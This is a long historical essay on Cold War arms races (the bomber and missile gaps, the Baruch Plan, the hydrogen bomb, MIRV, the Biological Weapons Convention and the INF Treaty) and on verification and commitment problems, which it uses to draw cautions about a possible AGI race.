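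Hiroshima explains the Soviet decision to race much better than espionage does. The Soviet government had the MAUD report for nearly four years without starting a large programme. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it. Stalin already distrusted the West, which helps to explain why he saw an American monopoly as intolerable and makes it doubtful that gentler American diplomacy would have satisfied him. He would probably have wanted a bomb once he learned that the Americans had one, even if they had never used it. But distrust alone had produced only a modest laboratory by 1945. Walker likewise finds it hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Japan.

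### The bomber gap

In the early 1950s a nuclear attack on another continent required bombers. At a rehearsal for Moscow's 1954 May Day air show, American attachés saw between 12 and 20 of a new long-range bomber that the United States called the Bison. At another show on 13 July 1955 they counted 28. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many as it flew. They worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from wartime German photographs. They then assumed two shifts of workers, steadily rising efficiency and a future second factory, and projected about 500 Soviet bombers by the early 1960s.

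The journalist Fred Kaplan explains the flaw in this estimate in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. The Air Force had separately calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its main targets in the United States. Analysts who assumed Moscow wanted this ability took the match between the two figures as confirmation of the estimate.

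In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested, mainly for B-52 bombers. Boeing built 744 of them in total. The Air Force had ordered the B-52 before anyone in the West had seen the Soviet Bison bomber, so the supposed bomber gap enlarged an existing programme.

Economists at the CIA, led by Edward Proctor, corrected the Air Force's estimate using their knowledge of how Soviet factories numbered their products. In photographs of Bisons they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was producing the planes in batches of five, while the Air Force estimate required batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also stood to gain from a high estimate, since a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one.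 Army intelligence, whose service competed for the same money, sided with the CIA. The Soviet Union built only about a hundred Bisons.

The Soviet Union put its main effort into missiles rather than bombers, and the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 ended the argument about bombers. American analysts dropped their forecast of a huge bomber fleet but still believed that Moscow wanted a force able to destroy America's. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) and kept the number 500.

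### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957. In November the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready in 1961. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by declaring in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

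The evidence already suggested that the forecast was too high. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs and then paused testing. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, told the CIA's director that the real number of tests must be higher, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20. Senator Stuart Symington, who had presidential ambitions, took up the claim. But if the count of six was right, the same reasoning meant that the forecast was wrong. CIA analysts slowly came to accept this, though they had no other estimate to replace the forecast.

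They also had to show that missile bases did not exist, but spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the analysts could always have looked in the wrong places. The CIA calculated that building the forecast force would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody could find signs of such an effort. A once-secret history released by the U.S. Defense Department records that in April 1960 an interagency working group found only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam. Officers of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, replied that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

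The table shows forecasts alongside the launcher counts that analysts later established. The figures come from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint.

| Middle of | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

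Army and Navy intelligence came closest in June 1961, estimating the current number at "a few". Colleagues had discounted the two services' earlier low estimates, partly because both services stood to gain if the Air Force bought fewer missiles. The Air Force had the opposite interest and put the number at 120 or more.

Two sources ended the argument. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the spy-plane flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later recalled that the new estimate showed four Soviet ICBMs against about 40 American ones. The declassified text, which the U.S. State Department published as *National Intelligence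 Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), is less exact. Most of the agencies put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, while the Air Force still estimated about 50. The figure of four in the table comes from later analysis. If Ellsberg's American figure is right, the United States had more ICBMs than even the 25 Soviet launchers at the top of most agencies' range.

By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that the new Kennedy administration knew by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. In March President John Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs faster. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines with long-range missiles.

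The Soviet Union was competing hard, but not yet in the number of ICBMs deployed, which was what Americans were counting. Its first ICBM was bulky, depended on railways and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In September 1961, analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and keep working on a smaller successor. The Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe.

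On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. TIME's *Our Real Strength* printed excerpts and noted that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric linked the speech to the Berlin crisis and to talks with the NATO allies. Khrushchev had withdrawn a deadline over Berlin four days before the speech, so in Moscow it looked like a deliberate humiliation. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied on 23 October that "the threat does not frighten us", as quoted by Weapons and Warfare.

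A week later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, of at least 50 megatons. Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric's speech, although some accounts treat it as a reply. The 1962 decision to put missiles in Cuba is easier to connect with the weakness the speech had exposed. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but it had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could reach it from Cuba. Its ICBM force also grew quickly. A later estimate published by the U.S. State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and by about 1970 it was larger than the American one. The speech cannot have caused all of this, since base construction for the new missiles had begun in 1959. But the American buildup had given Soviet leaders a much larger force to catch up with.

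### Belfield's warning about imaginary races

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, drew a warning about AI from these cases in 2022. Belfield argues that capable, well-meaning people became convinced they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and that the main effect of their work was to bring dangerous weapons forward, by perhaps a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for ICBMs. Belfield fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China and back a crash programme for AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Proposals for such a programme followed in 2024. Belfield recommends being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before starting a sprint, being suspicious of secrecy, and remembering that such projects cannot succeed without the experts.

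The estimate of a decade is speculative. Britain decided in 1941 to build a bomb, and Soviet physicists were already interested, so other countries might have built one by the early 1950s. But even a few years' delay could have mattered. Belfield points out that Stalin died in March 1953 and a bomb developed after his death might have been easier to bring under international control.

Judging the decision of 1941 by what historians learned later is also unfair. Suppose that a rival is racing with probability *q*, that racing would then avert a loss *L*, and that racing against nobody does harm *C*. Racing is the better choice if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently, if *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the harm, any chance above 10 percent that the rival is racing is enough. In 1941 Germany controlled most of Europe and had the scientists who discovered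 fission. With a monopoly on the bomb, it could have forced Britain out of the war or destroyed London, with nothing to deter Hitler. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew.

A real German programme might still have come too late, since three or four years from mid-1942 would have taken it to 1945 or 1946, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's colleagues, said after the war that the Americans would have bombed the factories anyway. Nobody could count on this in 1941. By the end of 1944, however, *q* was close to zero, and anyone whose only reason for building the bomb was Germany had the same reason to leave as Rotblat. For AI, the harm *C* could be very large, because haste would increase the shared hazard of a system that escapes control. If *C* equals *L*, the chance that the rival is racing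 has to be above one half to justify racing.

The missile gap was a weaker case for racing, because the United States could have protected itself without knowing how many missiles the Soviets had. RAND's analysts worried less about that number than about American bombers parked on a few exposed bases. Dispersing the bombers, sheltering them and putting missiles on submarines would have been useful whether the Soviets had four ICBMs or 400, and the shelters would not have threatened anyone. Kaplan found that the Air Force consistently resisted building shelters, partly because they would have weakened its case for more bombers.

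Secrecy prolonged the error, as Belfield says. After 1958 RAND no longer received the joint estimates and saw mainly Air Force figures. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected 50. Eisenhower was better informed. He had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. But he would not reveal the spy-plane flights that supported his view, so critics thought him complacent. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the episode set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

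Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949, eight weeks before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. American forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers were too low for much of the later 1960s, and before the Gulf War of 1991 Western agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. These examples are too few to give an error rate, and false alarms that became political scandals are easier to remember than less publicised mistakes. But the underestimates do mean that a government cannot correct for bias simply by assuming that every alarm is exaggerated.

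Better information did make the forecasts more accurate. In September 1961, the agencies used satellite photographs to forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91. But that estimate came four years after Sputnik, and a government that fears losing a race within two years may not be willing to wait that long. For AI, Belfield suggests watching for researchers who stop publishing, unexplained government spending and large concentrations of computing power, though it is harder to tell from above what a data centre is for than to recognise a missile base.

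### What the winner does before rivals catch up

Even a country that is right about its rival and wins the race has to decide what to do with its lead. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern, an independent writer on AI, asks people who want the United States to beat China to AGI, "then what?" If the United States won by a year or two, China would know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry. The United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking or bombing them, seek a worldwide ban on rival systems, share the technology, or enjoy fast economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and does not consider asking the AGI for a better idea a serious plan.

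Gwern's main precedent is the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. That might have preserved the monopoly, but Gwern thinks it was never going to happen. The United States proposed international control in 1946, without success. It also had few bombs to threaten anyone with, about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. When the Soviet test ended the monopoly, Truman responded with a larger programme that included the hydrogen bomb.

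Supporters of racing can reply that even a temporary monopoly may be valuable. Had Germany been close to a bomb, having one first could have deterred Hitler, which would have justified the project even though the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Supporters can also argue that AGI might strengthen its owner faster than rivals could copy it, which a stock of 13 bombs could not do. Both replies depend on facts that a government would need to establish before it started, namely that the rival is close and that the lead would last long enough to use. The government would also need to know what it was willing to do with that lead, which the United States had not decided in 1945.

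## 1946 to 1991: attempts to halt the nuclear and biological arms races

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to place them under international control, but the offer failed. Over the next 45 years American and Soviet leaders made many more attempts to slow their competition, and a few worked.

### The Baruch Plan and who would disarm first

The offer grew out of a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. The committee's technical consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could stop a government from diverting material from power stations to bombs, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium, run every plant with a military use, and spread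 those plants among many countries. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the committee hoped this balance would reassure governments that joining would not leave them defenceless if the scheme collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher by barring countries from using their Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations, and by starting the process with a survey of Soviet resources. Meanwhile, the United States could go on making bombs. Williams (2005) notes that it would eliminate its stockpile only once no other state could build a bomb.

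Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could learn where Soviet mines and plants were and then withdraw, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue.

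Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, they would consider how to enforce the ban only after that. The United States would have given up its whole arsenal without being able to check that other countries were keeping their promise.

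The usual answer to such a problem is to exchange concessions in small steps, but steps of equal value were hard to find because the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier to identify if the two countries had been equally strong. Baruch and Gromyko instead argued mostly about the veto, which mattered little because the other powers could go to war against a major power that broke the treaty, whatever the Security Council decided.

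In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers of Stalin's that show the Soviet position had shifted somewhat. After a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether, Stalin approved a call in November for permanent inspection bodies. But his crash programme to build a bomb was already more than a year old, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

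Better American terms would therefore probably have failed too. Few American officials wanted to trade away a lead that they expected to last for years. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that removing any one cause would not have prevented the failure.

### The hydrogen bomb and the fear of delay

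After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, several American physicists and officials pressed for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite a much larger reaction in heavy forms of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and none of the members present wanted to go ahead.

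They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted it to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed a conditional course, in which the president would invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries would very probably detect a test even without inspectors. The committee had also found that only a full explosion could show that a design worked, and that many explosions might be necessary. A country that cheated would therefore have had to reveal itself before it had a weapon it could rely on. The United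 States could also retaliate with atomic bombs, so it would have lost relatively little by holding back while the Soviet Union cheated, and it therefore needed less trust in the Soviet Union to hold back.

Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Soviets could build one, heard that they could, and said this left no choice. The United States did not propose the Fermi–Rabi pledge to Moscow. A Soviet group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and the Soviet government ordered one built within four weeks of Truman's announcement. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

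Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the committee had been basically correct. His view carries some weight because he was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded in 1952 largely to work on such weapons. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and kept building either way.

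If Sakharov was right, the pledge would not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might still have been a reasonable risk. The United States took less than three years from decision to test, so waiting for a Soviet test might have left it about that far behind, or less if it had continued research. By 1953 it had more than a thousand atomic bombs and had tested one of 500 kilotons, over 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, but Fermi and Rabi's argument depended on how much harm a few years' delay would do.

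### Multiple warheads: a lead that helped the follower

In the 1960s American engineers found a way to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. This technology, called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), multiplied the number of warheads without requiring more missiles, and it could overwhelm a missile defence. A once-classified history in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* also lists an improved "first-strike capability" among the expected benefits.

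Land-based missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) gave both superpowers a reason to fire first in a crisis, which makes a security dilemma severe. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each and that destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and have 800 left. Even so, neither superpower could count on disarming the other, because missiles on submarines would survive.

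The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968 and deployed them on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. *The Origin of MIRV* dates the Soviet deployments to 1975 on land and 1978 on submarines, while Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, puts the first Soviet deployment on land in 1974. The American lead on land lasted four or five years. Soviet missiles were larger, so the Soviet Union could put more warheads on each one. The US arms control agency foresaw this in 1969, when it calculated that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles could carry 3,200 warheads. According to a Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred such missiles, if accurate enough, could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

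There had been a chance to stop this. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests but could not count the warheads inside a finished missile, so a test ban was easy to verify only until one side had tested enough to deploy. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no more missile launchers, missile defences or MIRVs. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the American advantage, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the idea to the Soviets.

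Congress still wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the administration offered one on testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil. Kieninger's documents indicate that Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets countered with a ban on production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each proposal favoured the side that made it, because the Americans had already run many tests and could stop without much loss, whereas the Soviets had to test to catch up.

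In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an agreement that limited launchers but not warheads. The White House calculated that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. Kissinger assured senators that this lead would hold for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Before the agreement expired, the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In 1974 Kissinger said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, argues that this statement was insincere because everyone involved in the decision knew what would follow.

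It is uncertain whether the Soviets would have accepted a ban. They did not raise the matter in the first talks, and the CIA had already seen signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969. Potter (1977) called it a myth that the opportunity for a verifiable ban ended with the tests. Later experience partly supports Potter, since inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles under a 1991 treaty. But reaching that treaty took another two decades and a much friendlier Soviet government.

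### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and thought nuclear weapons were enough of a deterrent. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

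The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its own programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Biopreparat and military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were also cheating. They were therefore racing a rival that had already stopped, much as the United States had built missiles during the "missile gap" to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist.

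In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

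Nixon gave up biological weapons publicly and without conditions, and the Soviet Union expanded its own program. This counts against the hope that one side's restraint will reassure the other. However, the Soviets could not easily confirm from outside that he had given them up, because a vessel that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and it fits in an ordinary building.

### Why states refuse inspectors

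Inspectors could in principle have settled the doubts on both sides, but governments seldom let them in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who can confirm the absence of banned weapons also learn other things, such as where the bases are, how well they are guarded and what the country lacks. Access thorough enough to reassure one side may therefore expose the other to attack. Coe and Vaynman do not think fear of cheating explains the refusals, because a government can prove that it is complying by opening its territory.

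In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. A deal requires monitoring that is good enough to make cheating unprofitable but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

An invented example shows how the lower limit works. Suppose a secret weapons effort costs 1 unit a month and has a one in ten chance of succeeding each month. It would cost 10 units on average, which a deal would save. Suppose success would be worth 50 units more to the cheater than having no deal. A month of cheating then brings an average gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The cheater loses the benefits of the deal if the effort succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if it fails and monitors detect it. Let *τ* be the chance that they detect a failed attempt. If the cheater had been receiving the whole saving of 10,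 the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*). Cheating brings no net gain as long as *τ* is at least one third. If success were worth 100 instead of 50, *τ* would have to be at least eight ninths.

Now suppose that monitoring with *τ* above one half would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. If the weapon is worth 50, a deal is possible with *τ* between one third and one half. If it is worth 100, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

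Their historical cases fit this pattern. The naval powers of the 1920s limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain believed that only intrusive inspection could police limits on air and land forces, but resisted it because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq although his weapons programmes had stopped by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that organised his bodyguards, while the CIA was helping people trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he had weapons.

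Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all military build-up in the past two centuries, though this does not show that the trade-off caused all of it. The theory also depends on how severe officials thought the trade-off was, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may cite the need to protect secrets. Still, the same difficulty came up when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and company secrets at risk.

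### Services, laboratories and contractors

The people who build and operate a weapon usually lose more from a treaty than anyone else gains, and political leaders often need their consent. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk seemed willing to support a MIRV ban, but they left it out of the American negotiating position because the military would have openly resisted it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspections, although the evidence suggested that satellites would be enough.

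Presidents often won that consent by agreeing to new weapons. The Joint Chiefs supported the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere only after President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support for SALT I conditional on funding for a new missile submarine and a new bomber.

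The weapons laboratories also influenced policy. President Jimmy Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but in 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that they could not vouch for the stockpile without testing. One of them, Harold Agnew, later claimed to have helped change Carter's mind. Soviet weapons designers put similar pressure on their leaders. In 1969 two missile design bureaus were competing so bitterly for one contract that insiders called the dispute a small civil war, and the leadership ended it by approving both missiles.

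Coe and Vaynman think domestic hawks can block a treaty mostly because no safe form of inspection would convince them that the other side was complying. This explanation doesn't fit MIRV well, because the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban on flight tests even though it needed no inspectors. Biological weapons, by contrast, had few defenders in Washington, and Nixon was able to abolish the US programme by himself.

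### Promises that fail when power shifts

A leader who has won over the generals still has to decide whether the rival will keep its promise later. The political scientists James Fearon, in 1995, and Robert Powell, in 2006, explained why it may not, even when both sides know all the facts and would gain from a bargain. Their explanation, known as the commitment problem, is that a side about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

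Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 units a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The leader would win a war today with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the leader and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the follower. Both would do better with a split that gave the leader 65 and the follower 35.

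But suppose that the follower will acquire a new weapon within a year and would then win with probability 0.8. By that time 90 units remain, and the follower can expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war. It will not accept less, so the leader can get at most 28 of the remaining 90. Even if the follower concedes all 10 units from the first year, the leader gets at most 38, less than the 60 it can expect from fighting now. The follower would willingly promise the leader 65 today, but after a year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

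Whether the leader does better by fighting now depends on the size of the shift and the cost of war. If the weapon only made the two sides equal, the follower could expect 35 from a later war and the leader could keep up to 55. With the first year's 10, the leader could get up to 65 by waiting, which is better than fighting. With the large shift but a cost of 35 to each side, fighting now is worth only 35 to the leader, who could get up to 63 by waiting.

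During the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, some American generals followed this reasoning and wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The public was tired of war, the military had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and did not know where to aim them, and Soviet troops would probably have overrun much of Europe. American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

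A leading state that rejects war can arm faster instead, which is also costly and serves the same purpose. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection creates its own commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn.

### Repeated play when cheating goes unseen

Rivals who don't trust each other can sometimes sustain restraint if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that in each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a side gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If each side threatens to race forever after a breach, the threat sustains restraint as long as both value the next round at least half as much as the present one (*δ* ≥ 0.5).

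That result assumes that each side discovers a breach after one round. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for *n* rounds. The cheater gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every round afterwards, which is worth

5(1 − *δⁿ*)/(1 − *δ*) + *δⁿ*/(1 − *δ*) = (5 − 4*δⁿ*)/(1 − *δ*)

Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). It is at least as good as cheating unseen for *n* rounds when 5 − 4*δⁿ* ≤ 3, which means *δⁿ* ≥ 0.5. With four unseen rounds, *δ* must be at least about 0.84, and with ten, about 0.93. Biopreparat hid its real purpose from about 1973 to 1989. If a round is a year, that is sixteen rounds, which require a *δ* of at least about 0.96. Few governments may be that patient, since *δ* also has to cover the chance that a government loses power and its successor abandons the policy.

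If a side that races alone for one round wins so completely that it keeps the payoff of 5 for good, the other side can no longer punish it. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 3/(1 − *δ*) however patient the players are.

Restraint then depends entirely on catching the cheater before it finishes. Let *q* be the chance of this, and suppose that both sides race once the cheater is caught. Cheating is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q* per round on average, and restraint is at least as good when *q* is one half or more. If the winner would get 20 a round instead of 5, *q* must be at least about 0.9. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else, a deal is possible no matter how decisive the weapon is, because a state that sees the cheating at once can respond as fast as it could have without a deal.

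### Wohlstetter's objection

All these explanations assume that the two sides were reacting to each other. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, denied in 1974 that the Cold War followed such a pattern. If each side had been overestimating the other and overbuilding in response, American spending on strategic weapons should have risen, but adjusted for inflation it was well below the level of the late 1950s. The total explosive power of the American stockpile had also fallen by more than half since 1960. Through much of the 1960s, American intelligence had forecast too few Soviet missiles.

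Soviet behaviour also supported the argument. The Soviet Union kept adding missiles after the United States stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, later summed up the pattern: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

The history of MIRV also fits a simple spiral less well than people often suppose. Kieninger writes that Soviet missile defences around Moscow triggered the American programme, but he also records that Johnson authorised it in January 1965, before those defences became a pressing issue in Washington in 1966. *The Origin of MIRV* traces the idea to 1960–64. American planners wanted to hit more targets, and the Moscow defences gave them a further reason.

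Wohlstetter's figures refute the idea that budgets rose endlessly, but they do not show that the competition was harmless or that the rivals ignored each other. MIRV was attractive largely because it was cheap, so the United States could multiply its warheads while spending less. The classified MIRV history concedes that the weapons "probably contributed to an escalation of the arms race", since the Soviets could see them as preparation for a first strike. A country that keeps building while its rival pauses may be catching up, as the Soviet Union was after 1961. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze both arsenals because the freeze would have made its inferiority permanent.

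### What made the successful treaties possible

By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and it accepted limits on missile launchers in SALT I. Kieninger attributes the change to this new equality and to the cost of the Vietnam War, which made Americans reluctant to speed up the race. Coe and Vaynman emphasise satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone's permission. The military balance and satellite monitoring had both changed since 1964, so comparing that year's negotiations with SALT I cannot show which mattered more.

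At the same summit the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors per site. The reasoning was that a side able to shield its cities might dare to strike first, and that any shield would push the other side to build more missiles. A national defence would also have been hard to hide, because it needed enormous radars that took years to build. Self-interest also helped. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together, so officials who disagreed about the purpose could support the same treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that both superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance over other countries.

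The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles carried on trucks, which satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. In the second round, the negotiators narrowed the demand. Inspectors would watch the exit of one missile factory in each country, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to hide military strength. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

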